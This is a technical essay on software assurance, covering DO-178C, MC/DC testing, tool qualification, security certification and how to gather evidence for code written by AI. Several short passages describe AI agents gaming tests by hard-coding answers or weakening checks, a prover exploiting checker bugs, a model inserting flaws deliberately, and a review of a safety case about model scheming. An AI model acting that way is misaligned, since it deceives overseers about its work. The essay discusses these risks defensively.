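DO-178C requires developers to record which requirement each piece of the software serves. If the hospital's supplier did the same for its limit on password guesses, one chain might look like this:

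| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Nobody gets more than five wrong guesses a day at any account |
| High-level requirement | After five wrong guesses, the gateway blocks the user name until midnight |
| Low-level requirement | Convert the user name to lower case, add 1 to its count, and block it when the count reaches 5 |
| Source code | The function that records a wrong guess |
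| Test | Make five wrong guesses for "Anna", varying the capitals, then send the right password and expect a refusal |

Engineers can follow the chain down to look for requirements that have no code or no test, and up to look for code that serves no requirement, such as a line that copies passwords into a log file.

Some software requirements, such as one to convert text to lower case, may not come from any higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements, and developers have to report them to the people assessing the system's safety, who may see a consequence that the programmers missed. Where a requirement is linked to a test, the link shows only that somebody connected the two, so a reviewer still has to judge whether the test checks the requirement.

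### Four tests for "A and (B or C)"

Level A requires MC/DC, so the tests have to show that each condition can change a decision's outcome by itself. Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers, the panels on the wings that help it stop after landing, when A and (B or C) is true:

- A: the pilot has armed the system.
- B: the landing gear is carrying weight.
- C: the wheels are spinning.

Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

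| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Rise |
| 2 | False | True | False | Stay down |
| 3 | True | False | False | Stay down |
| 4 | True | False | True | Rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so they isolate its effect. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C.

At Level B, tests 1 and 2 would be enough because they produce both outcomes. But a program that checked only A would pass both tests. It would fail test 3, because it would raise the spoilers with no weight on the landing gear and the wheels not turning.

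Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives data on 20,256 decisions in the software of five airborne units. About 81 per cent had a single condition, but two had at least 36. With 36 conditions, MC/DC requires at least 37 tests. Testing all 69 billion combinations at 100 per second would take about 22 years.

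With so few tests, some wrong programs pass. Suppose the programmer writes "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C". All four tests still give the right result, and each pair still isolates its condition, so a coverage tool reports 100 per cent. But in a normal landing the gear carries weight and the wheels spin, so B and C are both true and the spoilers stay down.

There are 256 possible rules for turning three true-or-false conditions into a true-or-false result. The four tests eliminate 240 of them, leaving the correct rule and 15 others that each give a wrong result for at least one untested combination.

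A test of a normal landing would expose the spoiler fault, and an engineer working from the requirements would almost certainly write one. Tests therefore have to come from the requirements, with coverage used afterwards to look for gaps. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against filling a gap with a test derived from the code. Someone writing such a test will tend to assume the code's behavior is correct, and the test cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot.

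The result also depends on how the programmer writes the decision. "(A and B) or (A and C)" means the same as "A and (B or C)", but A appears twice in the first version, and neither occurrence can change without the other. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) distinguishes the strict form of MC/DC, which allows only the condition of interest to change, from a "masking" form, which lets other conditions change too if they can't affect the outcome in that test.

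Tests that execute every statement in the source code may still miss part of the compiled program. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that such tests may execute 75 per cent or less of the compiled instructions.

### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means gathering evidence that it does its job in a particular project. A companion document, DO-330, sets out five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding.

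| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It could miss an error, and developers also use its results to skip some other step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An AI model that writes code belongs in the first row. To qualify it for Level A software, engineers would have to develop the model to a standard close to that of the flight software and trace its requirements through its design. Nobody knows how to do this for a language model, which is made up of billions of numbers.

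But the qualification rule applies only when nobody verifies the output, so developers may use an unqualified model if they verify everything it writes by other means. Developers already do this with compilers. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), they rarely qualify a compiler because it takes so much effort. Instead, they test the compiled code on the real hardware and analyze any of it that they can't trace to the source.

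"Verify" here means meeting every objective that would apply to code written by a person, including the independent reviews at Levels A and B. The model therefore saves only the effort of writing the code. Moy and Ledinot report that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities, so the saving may be a small part of the total.

If a model reviews the code and people skip their own review, the model becomes a verification tool and belongs in one of the lower rows of the table. Even at TQL-5, the developers have to state what the tool must do and show that the installed version does it. They also have to analyse the impact of every change to the tool, which would be difficult with a model that its supplier updates without notice.

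Proofs can avoid this problem. Between 2014 and 2016, researchers working for NASA simulated the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. In one approach, the tool produced a certificate for each proof, and only the program that checked the certificates had to be qualified. An AI prover could likewise remain unqualified, while the much smaller checker would need TQL-4 or TQL-5. Engineers would also have to consider whether the prover has an incentive to exploit bugs in the checker, since honest authors were unlikely to trigger the recent bugs in Lean's kernel.

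### When a proof may replace tests

Before 2011 an aircraft maker that wanted to use proofs instead of tests had to negotiate an exception. DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, now says when this is acceptable. Cofer lists three general conditions:

- Every notation has a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method is sound, so it never reports that a property is true when it may be false.
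- The developers state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values that a sensor can send.

A proof doesn't run the code, so coverage measures such as MC/DC don't apply. DO-333 replaces them with four other activities. The developers show that they have proved each requirement fully, that the requirements specify an output for every input, and that no output depends on data it shouldn't depend on. They also look for code that serves no requirement. They have to do this by review or some analysis other than formal proof because, as Moy and Ledinot explain, no practical formal tool can find all such code without raising a large number of false alarms.

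If the proof is about source code, the developers must also show that the property survives compilation.

Airbus has replaced some tests with proofs in software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer writes the low-level requirements for each function as preconditions and postconditions, and a tool tries to prove that the C code meets them. Moy and Ledinot report that this takes less effort overall than testing each function, largely because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically when the code changes. Airbus still tests the assembled software, because its high-level requirements are in ordinary language and because timing and hardware behaviour need checking on the real machine.

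Dassault engineers tried using proofs to check that abnormal inputs to flight control software for business jets could not violate a few hundred assertions. One automatic method proved about 85 per cent of the assertions, and the engineers used a second method for the rest. The proofs replaced arguments that people had worked out by hand, so the company could not calculate how much testing the proofs saved.

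### Certifying security

Security certification has to deal with attackers, and with flaws that come to light after the product is on sale.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels, from EAL1, which relies on basic functional testing, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A laboratory evaluates the product against a "security target", a document in which the supplier states the product's security properties and expected environment. At higher levels, the laboratory examines the product more closely, but always against that target. Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, so the certificate was weak evidence about the security of a computer connected to the internet. The American scheme has since moved from numbered levels towards fixed requirements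 and tests for each type of product.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. It exempts medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must assess the risks, ship products with no known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of components and provide security updates throughout a stated support period. The Act requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

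Most manufacturers may assess their own products. Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that a small company must then work out for itself which of its scattered documents count as evidence. Product types that the Act lists as "important" or "critical" face stricter rules. Identity management systems are on the "important" list. If a supplier sold the hospital's log-in software as such a system, it could assess the software itself only by following recognised standards in full.

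After a presidential order in 2021, companies selling software to US federal agencies had to sign a form attesting that they followed secure development practices, such as protecting the computers on which they build software. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs, and can still ask for the form. An attestation is evidence about how a company works, so it supports claims about the software only indirectly.

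### What a signature proves

Build provenance is a signed record of which source code a file was built from, which service compiled it, and when. If the signing key and the build service are secure, the record proves that the file came from that source and that nobody has altered it since. In an assurance case, this supports the claim that the company ships the same software that was tested.

Provenance provides no evidence that the source code is correct, since a faulty program can have an accurate provenance record. In 2024 a maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, hid a backdoor in two official releases and signed them, so the signatures were genuine. Provenance is more useful against an attack like the one on the software company SolarWinds in 2020, when intruders inserted malicious code during the build and the company unknowingly signed the result. A record from a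 separate, uncompromised build service could have shown that the signed software didn't match its source.

A software bill of materials lists the libraries inside a product. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in the Log4j logging library in December 2021, many companies did not know which of their products contained the library, and they could have found out from such a list. But a list can't show whether a product uses the flawed part of a library or whether the other libraries have undiscovered flaws. It also usually omits code that a programmer or an AI model has copied into the source.

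### Fixed lists or free arguments

DO-178C sets objectives and leaves developers some choice of method, but it still specifies in advance most of the evidence they must produce.

A fixed list of required evidence makes certification more predictable, because developers know what to produce before they start and every applicant faces the same demands. Rushby, who broadly supports assurance cases, worries that a case written for one product may have no readers except its developers and a regulator, who may see what they expect to see. He proposes building cases from widely reviewed templates.

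A list of objectives makes certification only partly predictable if nobody has recorded the reasons for them. Holloway and Graydon describe attempts by the DO-178C committee to write a full rationale. The members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why each belonged at a particular level. Holloway and Graydon suspect this helps explain why applicants report that different assessors demand different things.

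Missing reasons become a bigger problem when technology changes. An applicant with a new method has to show that it is as good as the old one, which is hard if nobody has explained what the old one achieves. Bloomfield and Rushby see the wider choice of techniques as an advantage of assurance cases. Aviation authorities have taken some steps toward allowing more choice. The FAA, the American regulator, has worked on a short set of "overarching properties" that could become an optional alternative to DO-178C. In 2019, EASA and FAA officials set up a task force with industry that produced criteria for accepting other standards.

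The strongest argument for keeping the list is aviation's safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no commercial crash on record was due to a failure of software certified under the standard.

DO-178C's safety record depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, so the accidents don't count against DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon had already pointed out in January 2018 that developers who follow the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements.

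The record is also poor evidence about which objectives matter. Airliners have backup systems, trained pilots and thorough accident investigations, and no comparable fleet flies with software developed without the standard. Failures are so rare that removing an important objective would probably have no measurable effect for many years. Rushby accepts that present practices work but says "we do not really know why they are effective". This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about dropping objectives, but the record gives little support to the claim that the same list would work as well for a different kind of software.

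### Rules for code written by AI

Most new AI rules concern models that run inside a product, not models that help write ordinary software. In aviation, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) wrote that current certification assumes that people design software so that others can understand and audit it, and that engineers can trace the source code to requirements. A neural network that recognises runways breaks these assumptions because its behaviour comes from data. The two bodies planned to publish a standard for such systems in June 2026.

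Code written by an AI model can still satisfy the assumption about traceability. If the model writes ordinary C, engineers can read, trace and test it like any other C. But there may be no human designer available to explain why the code looks as it does.

In December 2024, ISO published a specification for AI components in vehicles. An older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, is more relevant to coding models because it covers development tools. Developers using it assess whether a tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the rest of the process is to catch that error. If that likelihood is high, the tool needs no qualification. The reasoning in DO-178C is similar.

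The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 covers medical devices that contain AI. An infusion pump program that was written by a model but contains no AI would still fall under the ordinary requirements for device software. The German and French security agencies addressed coding assistants more directly in October 2024, when they jointly warned that these tools are no substitute for experienced developers and that people need to check the generated code.

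The Cyber Resilience Act places its duties on the manufacturer, whoever or whatever wrote the code. A company that ships a vulnerability introduced by a coding assistant has to report and fix it, as it would if an employee had made the mistake.

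## Gathering evidence for code written by AI

Much of the evidence in a conventional assurance case comes from the people who wrote the software, and all of this evidence is weaker when the author is an AI. Human authors can explain the design, their training and earlier projects give some reason to trust their work, and their colleagues can read code about as fast as the authors write it.

A model's explanation of its code may not describe how the model produced it, but engineers can still use the explanation as a list of claims to check. For example, if the explanation mentions a lock that stops two parts of the program from writing to a file at once, they can test the lock or prove that it works.

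A record of competence is easier to collect for a model than for a person, since engineers can set a model thousands of tasks. But the record applies only to the version tested, with the tools and instructions it was given, and suppliers often replace their models. A model with a good average score can also get some kinds of task wrong almost every time.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of code changes they merged, within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, when about 90 per cent of new changes carried a label attributing them to AI. Total changes had roughly tripled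 since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes.

The company kept up mostly by moving review to AI:

| Share of changes with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by another person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares and the tripling start from the same baseline, the number of changes that no second person reviewed rose about ninefold. About half of all changes got a human approval with no comment, which is weak evidence that the approver examined the code.

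The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after they notice a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues warn that their measures also miss service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes with no trace of AI. The review rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. For "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50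 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

As people review code less, companies depend more on tests, but a change can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to judge 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers also judged human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68 per cent of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

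Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, but others were only untidy, so the share that passed the tests without solving the task is lower than one half. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments.

Newer models still fall well short of maintainers' standards. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also listed the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted share of the points. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average at launch, 45.5 per cent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 per cent. Because solutions can earn partial credit, these averages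 are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how such agents are measured.

Some of the requirements are not stated in the instructions. For example, a task may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part. A careful developer would fix both, but a test based on the description would check only one. Human developers miss such things too. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition often found overlooked edge cases when it checked those merged changes.

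An agent can also game its tests by passing them without doing the task. If it can see the tests, it can hard-code the expected answers or weaken the tests. Training that rewards passed tests rewards these tricks as much as real solutions. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) collected tests for known vulnerabilities in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, and their security experts found that many of the tests checked the program's text instead of its behaviour. A program could sometimes pass just by including the right comments. The experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

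Engineers can measure the problem by keeping some tests hidden from the agent. Suppose an agent's program passes 98 per cent of the tests the agent could see and 70 per cent of hidden tests drawn from the same requirements in the same way. The gap shows that the visible tests exaggerate how well the program works. It doesn't show whether the agent gamed the visible tests or made an honest mistake, but the visible results are poor evidence either way.

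### Working code that isn't secure

Ordinary tests are especially poor evidence of security, because they rarely include the inputs that an attacker would choose. Wu and colleagues built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that described what the software should do without mentioning security. Six leading models produced working code for between 74 and 91 per cent of the tasks, but the best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and was secure for only 25 per cent.

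In one task, an agent running the model Kimi K3 wrote code to import settings from an uploaded archive. It also wrote its own tests, found a fault in how the code handled damaged archives and fixed it. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The agent had used a standard library's default loader, which creates whatever kinds of object a file specifies, so an attacker could specify dangerous ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader instead.

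The models did best at memory safety, where 34 per cent of attempts produced code that both worked and was secure, compared with less than 1 per cent for preventing the exposure of private information. Wu and colleagues suggest that careful programmers routinely add memory checks, but protecting information depends on a policy that the instructions didn't state. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25 to 46 per cent but hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Exposure of private information remained a problem for every model given that sentence.

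These results don't show that people would do better. The researchers chose difficult cases, and most of the tasks were based on public vulnerabilities, which were mistakes earlier developers had made. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that such studies usually have no human-written code for the same tasks to compare with. Several of the researchers belong to the team that makes Qwen, one of the models tested. The researchers used Qwen to help write the tests, and it ranked in the middle.

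How often models write secure code depends heavily on the tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average secure-code rate of 56 per cent across more than 100 models over several years, and 68 per cent for the best recent model. Veracode sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its average is more than twice the best score in the harder benchmark.

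Existing code also affects how secure an agent's code is. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects that differed only in how secure some similar code elsewhere in the project was. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower when the similar code was less secure. In a separate test with small web applications, the share of correct and secure solutions was only about 3 points lower with insecure neighbouring programs than with no neighbouring programs. Warning the agents to be careful reduced the copying of insecure code but didn't stop it.

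Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had written, and the agents identified the flaw 70 per cent of the time. Asking an agent to review its own work is therefore worthwhile, although the test used only code with a known flaw and so doesn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms. The 30 per cent of flaws they missed are a bigger problem for an assurance case, because the same model both wrote the flaw and failed to recognise it.

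### When the checks share the author's mistakes

If one model writes the specification, the code, the tests and the review, a single misunderstanding can make all four wrong in the same way. Suppose a model misreads the requirements for 10 of 100 programs and, for 6 of those 10, repeats the misreading in everything it writes. At best, its own checks catch the other 4, leaving 6 wrong programs among the 96 that pass (about 6 per cent), however many checks it runs. A separate tester who catches 8 of the 10 leaves 2 wrong programs among 92 (about 2 per cent).

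Separate authors help less than one might hope, because people and models often make the same mistakes. In a classic experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than if their failures had been independent. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, especially in geometry.

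*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, but 21 of those 48 failed at least one of the next million. The worst of these failed on about 1 input in 100. This agrees with the 3/*p* rule, under which passing 200 tests supports only a claim that the failure probability is below 1.5 per cent.

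Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages didn't eliminate shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Take the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5). The circle through all three has a radius of 4.25, but a circle of radius 2 centred at (2, 0) contains them all. If the given circle has a radius of 3, the points fit, but the faulty programs would report that they don't. Another group of failures came from ambiguous wording in the specification, which programming skill would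 not remove.

Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote on each output, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each one.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They compared the number of failures that pairs of programs shared with the number expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests would share 6 × 6 ÷ 30 = 1.2 failures on average. The overlap was significantly greater than expected in 66 per cent of pairs on ordinary inputs and in 72 per cent on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

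Voting among five programs improved reliability only 44 per cent as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and only 24 per cent as much when all five came from the same model. Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed which tests its programs failed, while using a different model helped somewhat. Many of the 12 models were old or small. The stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models, so a pair of current models might do better, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

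Security results also support using different models. In the study by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models produced working, secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single model. Someone would still have to identify which of the six solutions was secure. All six models failed at the other 252 tasks.

An assurance case that relies on a second model therefore needs evidence that the second model catches the first model's mistakes. Engineers can test it on known faults, as they would before a vulnerability search, but should use faults that the first model has made. This test is a better measure of independence than whether different companies made the models, since both may have learned from much the same public code.

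### Three ways to produce code with evidence

Engineers can combine AI-written code with evidence in several ways, which leave different doubts:

| Route | Main evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A model writes the code, and a separate author chooses the tests | An estimate of how often the program fails in ordinary use | Rare inputs, attacks, and mistakes that both authors make |
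| A model writes the code, and engineers or another model then verify it | A proof for every permitted input | A wrong specification or a fault in the trusted base |
| A model writes the code and its proof together | The same, for code designed to be easy to prove | The same, and a specification adjusted to suit the code |

Testing works for almost any program and is the only one of the three that measures the finished product on real hardware. The tests are independent only if their author works from the requirements without seeing the code and the coding model does not see the tests. A person should decide the expected results wherever the requirements are ambiguous, because two models may choose the same wrong interpretation.

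Verifying code after it is written suits software that people already use, like the libraries that Claude proved free of crashes. It also lets engineers fix the specification before anyone tries to prove that the code meets it. However, ordinary code can be awkward to verify.

A model that writes code and proof together can structure the code to make the proof manageable. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 the written requirements for 47 basic RISC-V instructions and asked for an interpreter, a program that imitates a processor. The agent separated the logic of the instructions from the code that handles input and output. It wrote the logic in Rocq, with specifications and proofs, and translated it into C++ with a tool. Once started, the agent finished within 30 minutes without human intervention.

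The Rocq files contain 937 lines of program and 922 lines of specifications and proofs. The translation produced 2,848 lines of C++, and the agent added 88 unverified lines for input and output. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran on 98.2 million fuzzing inputs without crashing or freezing.

This is impressive engineering, but the same model wrote the specifications, code, proofs and tests. The jump instruction that caused trouble in SP1 shows how much the choice of theorem matters. One of the agent's theorems requires the last binary digit of the new address to be zero, which would have ruled out SP1's bug. Another requires the new address to equal the result of a formula that uses the same helper functions as the code. If the helper that widens a 12-bit number were wrong, the formula and the code would both produce the same wrong address, and the proof would pass unless a separate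 theorem covered the helper.

The tests don't remove this doubt, since the same model wrote them, and the fuzzer checked only for crashes and freezes. Running the standard RISC-V compliance tests, which other people wrote, would add evidence. The result also depends on the translation into C++, which Fang and Xiong assume is correct. Rocq's integers have no size limit, but the C++ program stores them in 64 bits, so the two agree only while every number fits.

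The agent failed to finish the same task in Dafny within 30 minutes. When a proof fails, Rocq shows the agent exactly what remains to be proved, but Dafny gave it little useful information when the solver ran out of time. This was a single comparison on one task, so it is only weak evidence about which tools suit AI agents.

High scores on program-verification benchmarks can also mislead. In an experiment by Vempaty and colleagues, nearly all the programs the verifier accepted had no postcondition, so an acceptance rate is useful only alongside the theorems the verifier proved.

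### Choosing evidence by the consequence of failure

He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. The severity of a possible failure is a sensible basis for that decision, because people don't have time to examine everything equally closely.

Engineers should begin by identifying the worst thing the code could do if it failed, or if an attacker took control of it, and nobody noticed in time. This depends on what the code can access as well as on its purpose. For example, a flaw in a program that prints a hospital's staff rota could expose patient records if the program runs with access to them.

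The next step is to see whether isolation can reduce the consequences of a failure. Suppose an AI-written program converts scans that patients upload. The hospital can run it in a separate process with a fixed amount of memory, no network connection and no access to the records. The hospital then has to show that the barrier works, which is usually easier than showing that a complicated converter never leaks a record. Isolation also protects against flaws that nobody has thought of.

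It can't make the output correct, so a distorted scan could still mislead a doctor. When the output matters, a small separate program can sometimes check it. For example, a model might write the complicated software that plans an infusion pump's doses, while a short program that people have written and verified blocks any dose above a safe limit. The limiter doesn't protect a patient from getting too little, so the assurance case needs separate evidence that the pump will deliver enough.

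For whatever danger remains, the hospital might divide the work like this:

| Worst remaining consequence | People write or approve | A different model may | Engineers must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuisance that staff notice and correct, such as a badly printed rota | The requirements | Write the tests and review every change | Nothing |
| A costly interruption, such as a day without appointment bookings | The requirements and the tests' expected results, and any change that is hard to reverse | Review the other changes, once engineers have measured what it misses | No crash or memory error in code that reads untrusted files |
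| A serious breach, such as access to patient records | The security policy, the formal specification and the list of assumptions | Search for attacks and write a second specification for comparison | The central security property, such as rejecting every wrong password |
| Injury or death, such as an overdose from a pump | The hazards, requirements and specification, and an independent review of the code | Look for further faults, without replacing any human check | The critical safety limits, for the compiled program where possible |

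The exact boundaries require judgement, and certified products must follow their own standards, including any rules on qualifying a model as a tool. In the lower rows, people focus on requirements and specifications because a misreading there can go undetected through every later check. People can approve a specification only if they understand it, so a short specification with worked examples is better evidence than a long one that someone has signed.

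A model could insert a flaw deliberately, which is another reason to prefer evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the author, such as a checked proof that the code meets a specification people approved.

If nobody can complete a required proof, engineers shouldn't treat more passing tests as a substitute. They can simplify the program until a proof succeeds, isolate it so that a failure does less harm, or give the task to a simpler component that people can write and verify themselves. If none of these works, the software isn't ready for that use.

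## Judging how much confidence a case deserves

An assessor reads an assurance case to decide whether people should rely on the software. Much of this work is asking how easily the same evidence could have appeared if the claim it supports were false.

### Weighing one item of evidence

Suppose a developer reports that a program passed its test suite. The assessor estimates that 90 per cent of good versions would pass, but so would 60 per cent of bad ones. (A good version might fail because of an unreliable test machine.) One measure of the weight of this evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, which also comes from Good and Turing's wartime work:

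log₁₀(chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false) = log₁₀(0.9 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 0.18.

The ratio inside the logarithm, 1.5, is the factor by which the evidence raises the odds that the claim is true. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure that always lies between −1 and 1. It divides the difference between the two chances by their sum:

(0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.2.

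Either measure is zero when the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true.

| Evidence | Log-likelihood ratio | Kemeny-Oppenheim | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program passes this suite | 0.18 | 0.20 | 60% |
| The program fails this suite | −0.60 | −0.60 | 20% |
| The program passes a suite that only 1% of bad versions pass | 1.95 | 0.98 | 99% |

Confidence in a program can be high after testing even if the tests were weak evidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with invented numbers in which a program that passes its tests is 99.5 per cent likely to be correct. But the example's assumptions already make the program 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing, and a third of incorrect programs would also pass, so passing the tests raises the probability by only one percentage point.

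New evidence helps most when it would be expected if the claim is true but surprising given the earlier evidence alone. Rerunning the same tests adds almost nothing. Suppose a static analysis tool passes 90 per cent of good versions and only 20 per cent of the bad versions that passed the tests. A pass from the tool then multiplies the odds that the software is good by 4.5. Combined with the factor of 1.5 from the tests, this multiplies the odds by 6.75, which turns even odds into a probability of 87 per cent.

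The assessor can measure a figure like the 60 per cent by planting faults in the program and running the suite. Otherwise, experts have to estimate it. Bloomfield and Rushby let them choose words, which a tool converts to numbers, such as 0.5 for "neutral" and 0.9 for "confident". A change from neutral to confident scores 0.26 on John Maynard Keynes's measure, which is the logarithm of the ratio of new confidence to old. Bloomfield and Rushby call that lukewarm, although the maximum from a neutral start is 0.30. The same change scores 0.95 on Good's measure, so scores from different measures aren't comparable.

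*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to weigh the evidence in Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that the exercise helped them think but that its outputs were not directly useful. They reported verbal ratings instead of probabilities because the probabilities were too subjective and the items of evidence overlapped. They rated DeepMind's tests as moderate support for the claim that the model didn't show expert-level stealth on those tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

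### Combining claims

Suppose a top claim needs ten subclaims to be true, and the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. In the worst case, the 5 per cent doubts never overlap, so they add up to 50 per cent and leave only 50 per cent confidence that all ten are true. If the subclaims are independent, that confidence is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If all the doubts have a single cause, such as a shared test oracle that may be faulty, it is 95 per cent.

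The assessor would need 99.5 per cent confidence in each subclaim to guarantee 95 per cent overall. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the same difficulty in a small fragment of a safety case, where each of the seven components needed 99.3 per cent. The researchers doubted that anyone could justify such figures, especially for judgements about future events.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations for carrying confidence up through a case, but in August 2025 they withdrew that advice for general use. In a large case the result is nearly always very low. It also rises when an author deletes a subclaim. Going from ten subclaims to nine raises the guaranteed confidence from 50 to 55 per cent, even if the deleted subclaim concerned a deadly hazard.

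Baconian probability avoids these calculations by counting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A score of 8|10, read as "eight out of ten", means that the engineers have identified ten defeaters and resolved eight. The score isn't a probability, despite the name. The two open defeaters might be trivial or fatal, and a case that scored 10|10 looks worse, at 10|12, after a diligent reviewer finds two more. An assessor learns more from reading the open defeaters than from the count.

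### Counterexamples to confidence calculations

In a 2016 study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence in an argument, only two of which came with any empirical assessment. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then varied them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the methods.

Some methods of calculating confidence let many strong subclaims hide a weak one. With simple averaging, nineteen subclaims at 95 per cent confidence and one at 5 per cent give 90.5 per cent overall. The result can also depend on how the author divides the argument. Two subclaims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

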